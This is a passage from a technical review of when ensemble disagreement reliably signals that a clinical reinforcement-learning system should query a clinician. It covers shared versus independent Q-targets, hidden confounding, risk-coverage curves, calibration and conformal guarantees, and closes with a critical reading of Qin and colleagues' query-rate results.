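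A fixed threshold such as 0.2 therefore has no fixed meaning. Dividing by the mean does not help, because α changes how widely the members scatter but not the value they scatter around. A rule that refers the 10% of patients with the most disagreement would be unaffected, because α does not change how patients rank. The theorem does not describe real networks exactly, since they are not linear and their training often stops early, but it does show that disagreement has no natural unit.

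### Independent and shared training targets

Q-values add a complication, because training moves each estimate towards a target that contains a later Q-value. In an ensemble, the developer has to decide whose later Q-value to use. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compare two choices:

Independent targets: yᵢ = r + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Shared targets: y = r + γ [ mean of Q(s′, a′) − standard deviation of Q(s′, a′) ]

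Ensemble members can each learn from their own estimate of later value (independent targets) or all learn from the same conservative estimate (shared targets). Both methods then score a treatment by the mean of the members' estimates minus their standard deviation, so that the policy avoids treatments whose values are poorly known.

Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed the two methods for infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. After training, a member's prediction for a later state is a weighted combination of the recorded targets, plus a remainder δ from its random starting weights. The matrix C holds the weights, and W = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … adds up the effects over later steps. The amounts that the two methods subtract from the value are

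Independent targets: √( average of (Wδ)² )

Shared targets: W √( average of δ² )

With independent targets, the penalty cannot be negative, because the remainders are added within each member before the standard deviation is taken. With shared targets, W combines the standard deviations themselves, and the penalty can be negative because some of the weights in W can be. Negative weights also occur in ordinary extrapolation, where a straight line through points at 1 and 2 predicts a value at 3 equal to twice the second value minus the first. Suppose two later states have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and weights of 1 and −0.5. The shared penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and subtracting it raises the treatment's score. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the independent penalty is √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8.

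Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random datasets with linear models to check that this can happen outside the theory of infinitely wide networks. They discarded runs in which repeated updating might diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one state. The datasets were pure noise, so this count doesn't indicate how often the problem would occur in hospital records.

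The choice between shared and independent targets also affected results on standard benchmarks. On simulated running and hopping tasks, ensembles of four with the shared target described above did worse than a single network. A shared target that used the lowest member's value matched independent targets with four members, but with 64 members its performance dropped sharply in 7 of 12 settings. On harder tasks, in which a four-legged robot had to get through a maze, both kinds of shared target failed completely, while independent targets beat the best earlier results, although the programs differed by two lines of code. Networks that shared most of their weights, like Osband and colleagues' heads, were also unreliable in the mazes, even with independent targets.

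These benchmarks measure how well a policy performs, not how well disagreement finds errors. But the formulas also matter for query rules, because members that all train towards the same target differ only in δ, the remainder for the current state and treatment. Uncertainty about later states then affects the mean but not the spread, so a query rule based on spread cannot detect it. Suppose many patients in the records received fluid, but fluid often leads to a state in which the policy would choose a rarely used drug combination. Members with shared targets can agree closely about fluid. If their targets are independent, their disagreement about the rare combination carries back to the decision about fluid.

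*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a chain of states in which the data contain only one action. When a policy was likely to choose the missing action at some point, an ensemble of 128 independently trained networks disagreed most in the early states, well before the gap in the data. The paper also derives the spread for infinitely wide networks with independent targets. For a fixed policy, this spread depends on the starting weights and on which states and actions the data contain, but not on the recorded rewards. Nanayakkara and colleagues resampled the patients, which allows the outcomes to affect the spread as well.

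Later work has not settled on one kind of target. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, use shared targets for running tasks and independent ones for mazes. They explain the failure in mazes differently, arguing that shared targets are too pessimistic and keep the program away from unfamiliar actions. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses independent targets to make its cautious estimate more accurate, while *GEM* (2026) trains all members towards a shared target. To interpret the spread of a clinical Q-ensemble, one needs to know whether its developers used shared or independent targets.

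### Why better models may disagree less

Disagreement can also shrink because each member is itself an average. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 networks to classify small photographs and grouped them into ensembles of up to 12. The larger the groups, the less they disagreed about unfamiliar images, and the worse their disagreement became at detecting those images. If the predictions of single networks have a standard deviation of σ, the averages of 12 independent networks have a standard deviation of σ/√12, or about 0.29σ. A hospital that replaced each member of its ensemble with an average of 12 networks would get fewer queries at the same threshold, although the records would be no more informative.

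Kirsch found a similar decline when single networks became wider, and hypothesizes that a wide network may act as a hidden ensemble. In the experiment with handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks grew, but it became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. As in the linear example, the scale changed while the ranking remained useful. The standard formula that Zanger and colleagues give for infinitely wide networks generally leaves some variance away from the training data, so Kirsch goes too far in arguing that these networks all converge to the same function and their disagreement disappears.

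In some architectures, the members hardly disagree at any size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studied graph neural networks, which make predictions for linked items, such as connected roads, by mixing information from neighbouring items. Across eight datasets, independently trained members converged to nearly the same function. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, so the weights still differed. An ensemble of five typically raised the likelihood of the test data, compared with one network, by less than 1% in classification and about 5% in regression, while the usual gain in computer vision is about 20%. On a traffic-speed dataset, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were so overconfident that it scored worse than a constant prediction.

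Vieira and colleagues explain part of this with a bound. If the members fit the labelled items exactly, their total variance over all items is at most

(ρ − E) / λ

where ρ is the average roughness of the members' predictions, meaning how much they change between neighbours, E is the least roughness that can fit the labels, and λ measures how well the other items connect to the labelled ones. Mixing information between neighbours tends to keep ρ small, which leaves the members little room to differ. The true values of the unlabelled items do not appear in the bound, so the members have to agree even where the smooth prediction is wrong.

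### Hidden causes in hospital records

Confounding produces the same pattern in medicine for a different reason. It arises when a factor missing from the records affects both which treatment patients receive and how they fare. In an invented hospital, half the patients with low blood pressure are frail, but the records do not show which ones. Without a vasopressor, 40% of frail patients and 80% of the others survive. The drug raises both survival rates by 10 percentage points. Physicians give it to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others.

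Among patients who received the drug, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% survived. Among those who did not, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72% survived. The drug therefore appears to reduce survival by 14 points. If everyone received it, 70% would survive, so an estimate of 58% is 12 points too low. The next table shows the results for an ensemble whose members estimate survival from resampled records.

| Treated patients in the records | Typical spread between members | Error from confounding |
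|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 12 points |
| 10,000 | 0.49 points | 12 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 12 points |

As the hospital collects more records, the ensemble members agree more closely on the wrong value, so a query rule based on their disagreement would trigger queries about this drug less and less often. Yet the physician at the bedside can often see that a patient is frail.

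Nobody could detect the mistake from the records either. They would look the same in a hospital without frail patients where the drug really reduced survival from 72% to 58%. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call such alternatives compatible worlds. They define a third kind of uncertainty, delphic uncertainty, as the variance of a treatment's value across these worlds. It remains even with unlimited data and no chance in the outcomes. In Young's terms, only data from a different source, such as a trial that assigns the drug at random, could remove it.

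To estimate delphic uncertainty, Pace and colleagues train an ensemble of models that each include a hidden variable for what the records leave out. They vary the models' architectures and assumptions about that variable, then measure how far the models' values differ. In a sepsis simulation, they hid whether patients had diabetes, although the simulated physician knew. Ordinary epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset grew, but delphic uncertainty did not. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on the hidden diabetes. The method can account only for confounding that the developers' models can represent. Other researchers have built deferral rules that allow for confounding directly.

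### When disagreement does track thin data

Defenders of ensembles can reply that disagreement was only ever meant to reveal where records are scarce, and under certain conditions it provably does so. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features φ of the state and treatment. In these problems, the spread of bootstrapped Q-functions estimates a quantity proportional to

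√( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

where Λ adds up φφᵀ over all the records. The quantity is small when many records resemble the case and large when few do. Wen and colleagues work out the simplest version, a table with a separate entry for each combination of state and treatment. If a combination appears N times, the quantity is 1/√N, so it is 0.5 for 4 records, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) reaches an equivalent result for another way of generating varied Q-functions, also under linear assumptions.

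Besides linearity, these proofs require the spread among members to match the uncertainty that the records leave about the values. Ordinary random starting weights do not guarantee this, as Young's theorem shows. The proofs also require the features to include whatever makes patients differ. If frailty is not among the features, 10,000 records of mostly frail patients count as ample data for a patient who is not frail.

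Neural networks meet these conditions only approximately. In a small regression test, Bai and colleagues found that the disagreement of ten networks rose smoothly with distance from the 60 training points. In reinforcement learning, however, they found that penalising disagreement on the recorded data did not adequately control the values of unrecorded actions, so they added artificial training examples for those actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues also needed an extra constraint when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, such as expert demonstrations. Hospital records may also cover a narrow range of behaviour where most clinicians follow the same guideline.

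Some evidence suggests that the signal is still useful in practice. Zanger and colleagues trained programs on data from an expert that systematically failed certain navigation tasks, and let them reject some tasks in advance. On the largest grid, rejecting tasks at random gave an average return of 3.4, while rejecting those with the most disagreement gave 4.6 with 3 ensemble members and 6.5 with 35. A method that measured only how unfamiliar the starting situation was did worse than random rejection, at 2.3, presumably because the gaps in the data came later in the task.

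Scarce data is only one source of error, and in medicine it may not be the largest. Suppose physicians in the invented hospital had given another drug to 100 patients, chosen without regard to frailty. The members' estimates for that drug would have a spread and a typical error of about 5 points each. The estimates for the vasopressor, which 10,000 patients received, have a spread of 0.5 points but an error of 12. Under a query rule based on spread, the system would ask a clinician about the rarer drug but make the vasopressor decision without asking.

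## Calibrating the signal and choosing a threshold

A query threshold can rely on two properties of the disagreement score. The first is ranking: wrong decisions tend to get higher scores than right ones. The second is scale: a score of 0.2 goes with the same error rate in every ward, for every treatment and from one year to the next. A score can rank decisions well without having a consistent scale. In the linear model with random starting weights, for example, the choice of α changed every patient's score but not the order of the patients.

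If a hospital's clinicians have time to review 130 of every 1,000 decisions, the system can send them the 130 with the highest scores, which requires only a ranking. To meet a safety requirement such as "at most 5% of the decisions the system keeps may be wrong", developers must also know the error rate at each threshold. If one threshold is to serve several treatments or hospitals, a given score must indicate the same risk of error in all of them, and often it doesn't. For software that checks organ outlines before radiotherapy, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* uses validation data to set a separate threshold for each organ, so that the software catches a required share of the outlines that need revision.

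Scale also matters when clinicians act on a stated probability. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient will not develop lung cancer. If the patient's true risk is 30%, the prediction will most likely be correct, but knowing the risk could change the care plan.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 80 are wrong. It queries a clinician about 130 of them, including 40 of the wrong ones. The other 40 errors are among the 870 decisions it keeps, so its retained error rate is 40/870, or 4.6%. If it chose the 130 queries at random, it would catch only about 10 errors, and its retained error rate would stay at about 8%.

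The table shows this hypothetical system at six thresholds. The last column assumes that clinicians fix 80% of the wrong recommendations they receive and change 10% of the correct ones to wrong ones.

| Queries | Coverage | Errors caught | Errors kept | Retained error rate | Total errors after clinicians answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 80 | 8.0% | 80 |
| 50 | 95% | 22 | 58 | 6.1% | 65 |
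| 130 | 87% | 40 | 40 | 4.6% | 57 |
| 300 | 70% | 60 | 20 | 2.9% | 56 |
| 500 | 50% | 72 | 8 | 1.6% | 65 |
| 800 | 20% | 79 | 1 | 0.5% | 89 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the retained error rate against coverage. If queries are chosen at random, the curve is flat, here at 8%. A perfect ranking would put all 80 errors first, so the curve would reach zero after 80 queries. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system falls short of this ideal at each coverage. At 87% coverage, the invented system falls short by 4.6 percentage points. A better score might not close this whole gap, because some outcomes depend on chance and can't be predicted.

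The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area is the average retained error rate over evenly spaced coverages. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 2.2%, compared with 8% for random queries and 0.3% for a perfect ranking.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to errors in the most confident decisions. If only the most confident of 1,000 decisions is wrong, the retained error rate is 100% when the system keeps one decision, 50% when it keeps two, and so on. This error adds 0.75 percentage points to the area, about eleven times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking. Traub and colleagues instead divide the kept errors by all decisions,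 including the queried ones, so the most confident error counts only twice as much as the middle one. In their benchmark, this changed the top three of 13 scoring methods on five of six datasets. On one set of photographs, the most confident apparent errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so the ordinary area may penalise a system for mistakes in the reference answers.

Both areas include coverages that a hospital would never use, such as 20%. A hospital that has chosen a maximum error rate can instead compare systems by their coverage at that rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this comparison for software that identifies molecules. At a maximum error rate of 3%, the invented system's coverage is about 70%.

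### Why a low query rate proves little

The query rate depends on the scale of the disagreement score as well as on the errors. For example, replacing each ensemble member with an average of four networks roughly halves the disagreement, so at the same threshold the system might send 40 queries instead of 130. If those 40 include 18 errors, 62 errors remain among the 960 decisions the system keeps, a retained error rate of 6.5%. Clinicians would have less work, but only because the ensemble members disagreed less. An ensemble whose members always agree would never send a query, and its retained error rate would be the full 8%.

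Qin and colleagues present their query rates as a sign of efficiency. Their method queried 13.1% of cases in the simulator and 39.9% in the ovarian cancer data, the lowest rates of the five methods they compared. They attribute this to the method accurately identifying ambiguous cases. The rates alone can't support that explanation, because they don't measure how many of the queried decisions were wrong. The shared threshold of 0.2 doesn't support it either, because a coefficient of variation of 0.2 has no established relation to a variance of 0.2, and the system uses variance when it has no ensemble.

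*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* recommends that developers report coverage, the share of cases not referred, together with performance on those cases. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* reports both for a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Accuracy on the remaining images was at least 90% after referring the most uncertain 20%, compared with about 87% after referring a random 20%.

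### When a query is worth its cost

The retained error rate leaves out what happens to the queried cases. At 130 queries, the clinicians in the example correct 32 of the 40 wrong recommendations and wrongly change 9 of the 90 correct ones. That leaves 40 errors in the cases that weren't queried, 8 uncorrected errors and 9 new ones, for a total of 57, compared with 80 if the system never queried anyone. If the signal were useless, so that the 130 cases were in effect picked at random, the same clinicians would correct about 8 errors and introduce about 12, and the total would rise to 84.

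Some evaluations avoid this issue by assuming that clinicians make no errors. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* does this, so it scores only the cases that the model keeps. This is a reasonable way to isolate the model's performance, but it can't show when to stop referring. The retained error rate improves all the way down the table, while the total number of errors is lowest somewhere near 130 to 300 queries. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, likewise found that a given combination of human and AI has an optimal balance between the two.

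A rule for finding the balance compares the harm that a query is expected to avoid with its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *H* the harm of a wrong decision and *C* the cost of asking, in the same units as *H*. Let *r* be the chance that the clinician corrects a wrong recommendation and *s* the chance that they spoil a sound one. The system should query if

p × r × H − (1 − p) × s × H > C

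which is the same as

p > (C/H + s) / (r + s)

With *r* = 0.8, *s* = 0.1 and free queries, a query is worthwhile if *p* is above 11%. In the table, going from 130 to 300 queries adds 170 decisions, of which 11.8% are wrong, so the extra queries barely help. Only 6% of the next 200 decisions are wrong, so querying them does harm even though the queries are free. If a query costs a twentieth as much as a wrong decision, the minimum *p* rises to 17%. If the possible mistake is also only a fifth as harmful, the minimum rises to 39%.

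This rule needs a signal with the right scale, because it uses *p* as a probability. It also shows that ranking by the chance of error is not enough for a capacity-based threshold when the harm of a mistake varies between patients. The hospital should then fill its 130 places with the cases where a query avoids the most expected harm. Zhao (2026) adds in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the right response to uncertainty depends on how reversible the action is. More uncertainty is acceptable for a reminder message than for a drug.

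The values of *r* and *s* are the weak point, since clinicians may do worse on referred cases than on ordinary ones. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, proposes assuming the least favourable plausible responses until there are enough real answers. If *r* could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 and *s* anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the cautious choice is *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2. The minimum *p* is then 25%, even if queries are free. The system therefore asks less often at first and misses some useful queries.

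Zhu argues more broadly that uncertainty alone does not justify interrupting a clinician. A question is useful only if some plausible answer would change the result, lower the remaining risk or show that the clinician should take over the case. Zhu calculates a question's net value by taking the expected harm of the best option without an answer, then subtracting both the expected harm of the best option after the answer and the burden of asking.

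Suppose a patient is equally likely to be frail or not, and the records don't show which. The recommended drug has an expected harm of 14 points if the patient is frail and 6 if not, an average of 10. An alternative drug has an expected harm of 8 points if the patient is frail and 16 if not, an average of 12. Without knowing whether the patient is frail, the system should choose the recommended drug. If a clinician answers that question, the system can choose the better drug in each case, and the expected harm falls to (8 + 6)/2 = 7. If we count the burden of asking as 1 point of harm, asking has a net value of 10 − 7 − 1 = 2. But if the alternative drug is unavailable, the patient gets the recommended drug whatever the answer, so the harm stays at 10 and asking has a net value of −1, even though the uncertainty about frailty is the same.

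Zhu developed the argument for software that outlines structures in medical images, and limits the claims to that task. The clinician can correct an outline with a few clicks, but only if the software can produce an acceptable outline from them. Zhu suggests training a separate model to predict whether a case is correctable. The paper has no trial data, and Zhu concedes that the proposal fails if such a model does no better than chance at a new hospital. But the underlying logic comes from decision theory and applies equally to treatments. It implies that when an ensemble's predictions show a large spread, the system should ask the clinician only if the clinician has information or options that the system lacks.

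### Recalibrating on held-out cases

Developers can convert a disagreement score into a probability of error using cases with known answers that were not used in training. They group these cases by score and calculate the error rate in each group. If 3% of decisions with scores near 0.1 were wrong, and 12% of those with scores near 0.3, the system can replace 0.1 with 3% and 0.3 with 12%. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a curve in which the estimated error rate never falls as the score rises. Developers can then use the resulting probabilities directly in the cost rule.

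Such a curve cannot improve the ranking. As Rabanser and Papernot point out, recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change the system's decisions at any given coverage. If the clinicians have time for 130 queries, they see the same 130 patients and catch the same 40 errors. Broad groups can make the ranking worse, because every case in a group receives the same score and the choice between them becomes arbitrary. In *Automated identification of chest radiographs with referable abnormality with deep learning*, the model overestimated the probability of abnormalities. Simple recalibration improved the probabilities but did not change the model's ability to separate normal from abnormal images.

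Rabanser and Papernot tested several methods on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor, improved calibration but hardly reduced the distance from a perfect ranking. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging the five predictions changes the order of the cases. This result supports ensembles in general more than it supports disagreement as a score.

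Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning*, seem to contradict this. They compared several network designs, uncertainty measures and training-set sizes on images of diabetic eye disease. Referral worked much better with well-calibrated models, and recalibrating a trained network helped it identify hard-to-classify images. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern across 25 clinical conditions. The worse the calibration for patients who had the condition, the less the model gained from rejecting its least confident predictions, and for some conditions rejection made performance worse.

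This may be partly because better models tend to be both better calibrated and better at ranking. It may also be because developers recalibrate the members before the system computes its uncertainty score. Suppose two members give patient A probabilities of disease of 0.50 and 0.70, and patient B 0.90 and 0.99. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.09, so A looks more uncertain. If both members are overconfident and the developers halve their log-odds, the probabilities become 0.50 and 0.60 for A, and 0.75 and 0.91 for B. The gaps are now 0.10 and 0.16, so B looks more uncertain. Recalibrating the members can therefore change who gets referred, while an order-preserving recalibration of the final score cannot.

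### Guarantees from conformal prediction

A threshold that gave 5% errors on held-out cases may give more on new ones, because the developers chose it to suit that sample. Conformal prediction corrects for this. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) describes the standard procedure. For each held-out patient, the developers compute a score for how poorly the model predicted the true answer, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. With 99 patients and a target of listing the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, they take the 90th-smallest score as the cutoff. If it is 0.85, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15 for each new patient. It could then query an expert whenever the list contains more than one diagnosis, or none.

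If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which is also the chance that the list contains the true diagnosis. This holds for any model, but a bad one will produce long lists and many queries.

A related method controls errors directly. *CARE* (2026), which applies it to AI summaries of medical documents, states the theorem. Adapted to queries, the procedure lowers the threshold until

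(errors among the kept held-out decisions + 1) / (held-out decisions + 1) ≤ target

With 999 held-out decisions and a target of 5%, the system may keep at most 49 errors, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5%. The 1 added to the error count allows for the possibility that the next decision is an error too. The theorem then guarantees at most a 5% chance that the next decision is both kept and wrong.

A system can meet the target and still often be wrong when it decides alone. If it refers 900 of 1,000 decisions to experts and gets 40 of the other 100 wrong, it meets the target because those errors are only 4% of all decisions, even though 40% of the decisions it makes alone are wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides separate procedures for limiting the total risk and the average risk per case the system keeps. A hospital with a fixed limit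 on overall harm would use the first, while one that wants the system to act alone only where it is reliable would use the second. Both procedures also work for graded harms, such as the size of an error in predicting how long a patient will stay in intensive care.

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the new cases and the held-out cases could have come in any order. In practice, the new cases have to resemble the old ones, and a new hospital, a revised guideline or a different mix of patients can break this assumption. Rabanser and Papernot found that uncertainty scores separated right from wrong predictions less well as test images differed more from the training data, including in cancer detection at a different hospital. Bai and Jin extend their method to populations with a different mix of patients, as long as the relation between patients' features and outcomes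 stays the same.

The assumption is even harder to meet in treatment systems. Successive hours from one patient resemble each other, so 10,000 recorded hours from 200 patients are not 10,000 independent tests. Zhao notes that a policy that changes treatments also changes the states patients reach, so even a new patient from the same hospital may leave the familiar population after a few decisions. In a system that keeps updating its models, like that of Qin and colleagues, the scores change after every update and the old threshold loses its guarantee. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. An overall rate of 5% can consist of 2% for most patients and 20% for a minority.

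### Why value estimates are harder to calibrate

The steps so far require held-out cases with known answers. A biopsy or a panel of specialists can provide the answer for a diagnosis. For a treatment decision, the answer is the option that would have been better for the patient, but hospital records show only the outcome of the option the patient received. Nobody could therefore count the 80 errors in the worked example from those records.

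The outcome of the treatment the patient did receive is also a poor check. A death doesn't show that a predicted 70% chance of survival was wrong. The recorded outcome also depends on the later treatments clinicians chose, while the Q-value estimates the outcome if the system's policy had chosen them.

*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) offers a partial solution that uses the one-step targets from Q-learning in place of final outcomes. The method groups recorded states by predicted value and checks whether the average target in each group matches the prediction. If the system predicted 6.0 for 500 patient-hours, but the immediate reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state averages 5.2, the method lowers the prediction to 5.2. This correction also changes the predictions used in the targets, so the method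 repeats it several times.

Because clinicians chose the recorded treatments, the method has to reweight the hours to represent the new policy. If the policy would always give a drug that clinicians gave in 2% of similar states, each hour with that drug counts 50 times, and a few patients can dominate the result. Van der Laan and Kallus reduce the dependence on these weights by adding a model of the targets, so the correction is unbiased if either the weights or the model is right.

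They also prove a bound on the error that remains:

value error ≤ K / (1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

*K* is larger when the policy leads to states that are rare in the calibration data. The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible correction based only on the original prediction. Suppose the system predicts 6 for every patient, but the true value is 2 for frail patients and 10 for an equal number of others. The predictions are calibrated on average, but each one is wrong by 4 points. Recalibration can't fix this because both groups have the same prediction and would receive the same correction. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the bound can be large even when the errors are small.

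Hidden causes are a worse problem, because a wrong estimate can look correct when checked against held-out records. In the invented hospital where physicians gave the vasopressor mostly to frail patients, the estimate of 58% survival was 12 points too low. It would still match the held-out records exactly, since they come from the same physicians. Recalibrating would not correct the error, and a conformal threshold based on those records would be affected by it too.

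Developers can work around the missing outcomes by calibrating something that the records do show. Eghbali and colleagues' ConformalDQN calibrates the probability that clinicians would choose a given ventilator setting, which shows whether a recommendation is usual but not whether it is right. To count wrong treatment decisions, developers need the outcomes of both options from the same starting point, which they can get only by simulating the patient.

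## Experiments on simulated patients and tasks

In a simulator, developers can give a patient fluid, record what happens, then return to the same starting point and give a vasopressor instead. They can then see which recommendation was wrong and whether the ensemble disagreed about it. They can also repeat a run with different random numbers, or change the patients halfway through and see how the query rate changes.

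The results depend on the simulator's rules. Developers who write the rules by hand know the truth about the simulated patients but have to assume that real patients behave similarly. Other developers train a model on patient records and use its predictions as the simulated patient's outcomes. Such a model, often called a digital twin, can inherit confounding from the records, just as value estimates do.

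A learned simulator can also predict the general course of events well and still get the effect of an action wrong. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three models of a simulated running robot by applying the same actions in the model and in the original simulator. The models predicted the direction of the overall change nearly correctly, but their predictions of an action's effect on the robot's speed were worse than assuming no effect. Five models of another design did about as well as that assumption. A digital twin could likewise forecast blood pressure accurately, because most patients change little from one hour to the next, but misjudge the effect of a drug.

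### Qin and colleagues' patients

Qin and colleagues (2025) describe a hand-written simulator with ten patient features, including blood pressure, glucose and oxygen saturation, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The five treatments are three drugs, a combination and a placebo. Each treatment moves the features by a set amount, with some interactions and a little noise. The reward penalises readings far from 0.5, adds a bonus when important readings move towards it, and subtracts the cost of the treatment. The training records come from a cautious simulated doctor who treated 10,000 patients for up to 50 steps each.

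The researchers trained a digital twin on the records, along with an outcome model that predicts the reward for each treatment. The twin explained about 82% of the variation in patients' next states. The researchers then scored every policy in the twin, although the hand-written simulator could have provided the true outcomes. The scores therefore include the twin's errors, which the researchers could have avoided by using the simulator.

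In their 2026 paper, Qin and colleagues added 587 ovarian cancer patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. The records contain 2,552 treatment events, and the reward is 1 if the patient becomes tumour-free and 0 otherwise. The recorded treatments were real, but the outcomes of the recommended ones again came from a digital twin. The table compares the method with four standard ways to learn Q-values.

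| Method | Return, simulated patients | Query rate, simulated patients | Return, cancer data | Query rate, cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 37.73 | 13.1% | 33.26 | 39.9% |
| Double deep Q-network | 36.71 | 13.7% | 14.06 | 42.7% |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | 37.51 | 14.5% | 7.03 | 57.4% |
| Deep Q-network | 36.70 | 15.5% | 1.58 | 45.1% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 16.26 | 20.8% | 1.68 | 41.2% |

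On the simulated patients, the method achieves the highest return, but only by a small margin. The 2025 paper reports a 95% interval of 35.26 to 39.47 for the method's return, and the results of three of the four competitors fall within that interval.

The lead on the cancer data is much larger but hard to interpret. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a return of 33.26 requires at least 41 steps, even if every step earns a reward of 1. The average patient in the data had about four treatment events. If the researchers standardised the rewards as they did in 2025, the minimum would still be 23 steps. The returns therefore seem to come from simulated courses of treatment many times longer than the real ones.

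Qin and colleagues also compared the system's recommendations with the recorded treatments for five cancer patients, and all five matched. They acknowledge that a match doesn't show that the treatment was the best one, since two of these patients still had a tumour at follow-up. Cancer specialists who reviewed the system's reports said that it flagged ambiguous cases appropriately, but the paper gives no counts. The paper's stated limitations are its retrospective evaluation, possible unmeasured confounding and the lack of external or prospective validation.

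### What the query rates show

To test the system online, the researchers fed it a stream of simulated patients. After 1,000 cases, they raised the age of every new patient by 0.3 on the normalised scale, or about 22 years. This could have been a good test of disagreement as a signal, because the patients became less familiar at a known moment. If the signal works, the query rate should rise then. But both papers give only one query rate per method for the whole run, so readers can't tell whether it did.

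Some of the differences between these rates are very small. The cancer test set has 59 patients, or roughly 257 treatment decisions at the average number per patient, so the gap between 39.9% and 41.2% amounts to about three decisions. The paper reports that its method reduced queries by 15.5% to 37.0%, which are the reductions compared with the deep Q-network and conservative Q-learning, respectively, on the simulated patients. The reduction was only 4.4% compared with the double deep Q-network on the same patients, and 3.2% compared with conservative Q-learning on the cancer data. On the cancer data, conservative Q-learning had nearly the same query rate as the paper's method but about a twentieth of its return, so the query rate is a poor measure of the quality of the recommendations.

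The queries had little chance to improve anyone's treatment. The outcome model stood in for the expert, and it returned a reward for the treatment in question rather than a better treatment. The same kind of model supplied the rewards inside the digital twin, so the simulated expert provided no information that the evaluation lacked, such as whether a patient looked frail. According to the 2025 paper, all methods also received exactly the same sequence of patient states. If so, neither a recommendation nor an answer could change what happened to a patient in the stream.

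The safety results don't show whether querying experts makes treatment safer. Every method scored 100% on the online safety check, including conservative Q-learning, which had poor returns. The score comes from a separate set of rules that checks vital signs and drug conflicts before any treatment goes ahead, with or without a query. To measure what queries add to safety, the researchers would have had to run the same policy with and without queries and compare the two on a safety measure that could show a difference.

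The meaning of the 100% score is also unclear. If the starting readings are independent, the simulator's distributions put about half of new patients outside the permitted range for blood pressure, heart rate or glucose. A perfect score must therefore reflect something narrower than whether patients' readings were normal.

It is also unclear which signal triggered the queries. Both papers label their method "BCQ", the name of the offline policy, which has no ensemble and uses the variance of the patient's state instead. The 2025 paper says the online version used five Q-networks, so its 13.1% query rate probably reflects ensemble disagreement. For the four competitors, it says only that they used the same trigger. If they all used state variance on the same stream, their query rates would be identical, because a patient's state variance does not depend on the policy. Their rates range from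 13.7% to 20.8%, so either the signals differed or the methods received different parts of the stream.

The number of labels that each method collected points to different parts of the stream. If every label came from a query, dividing the labels by the query rate gives the length of the run:

| Method | Labels collected | Query rate | Implied number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 1,620 | 13.05% | 12,400 |
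| Double deep Q-network | 1,400 | 13.70% | 10,200 |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | 1,420 | 14.49% | 9,800 |
| Deep Q-network | 920 | 15.48% | 5,900 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 800 | 20.84% | 3,800 |

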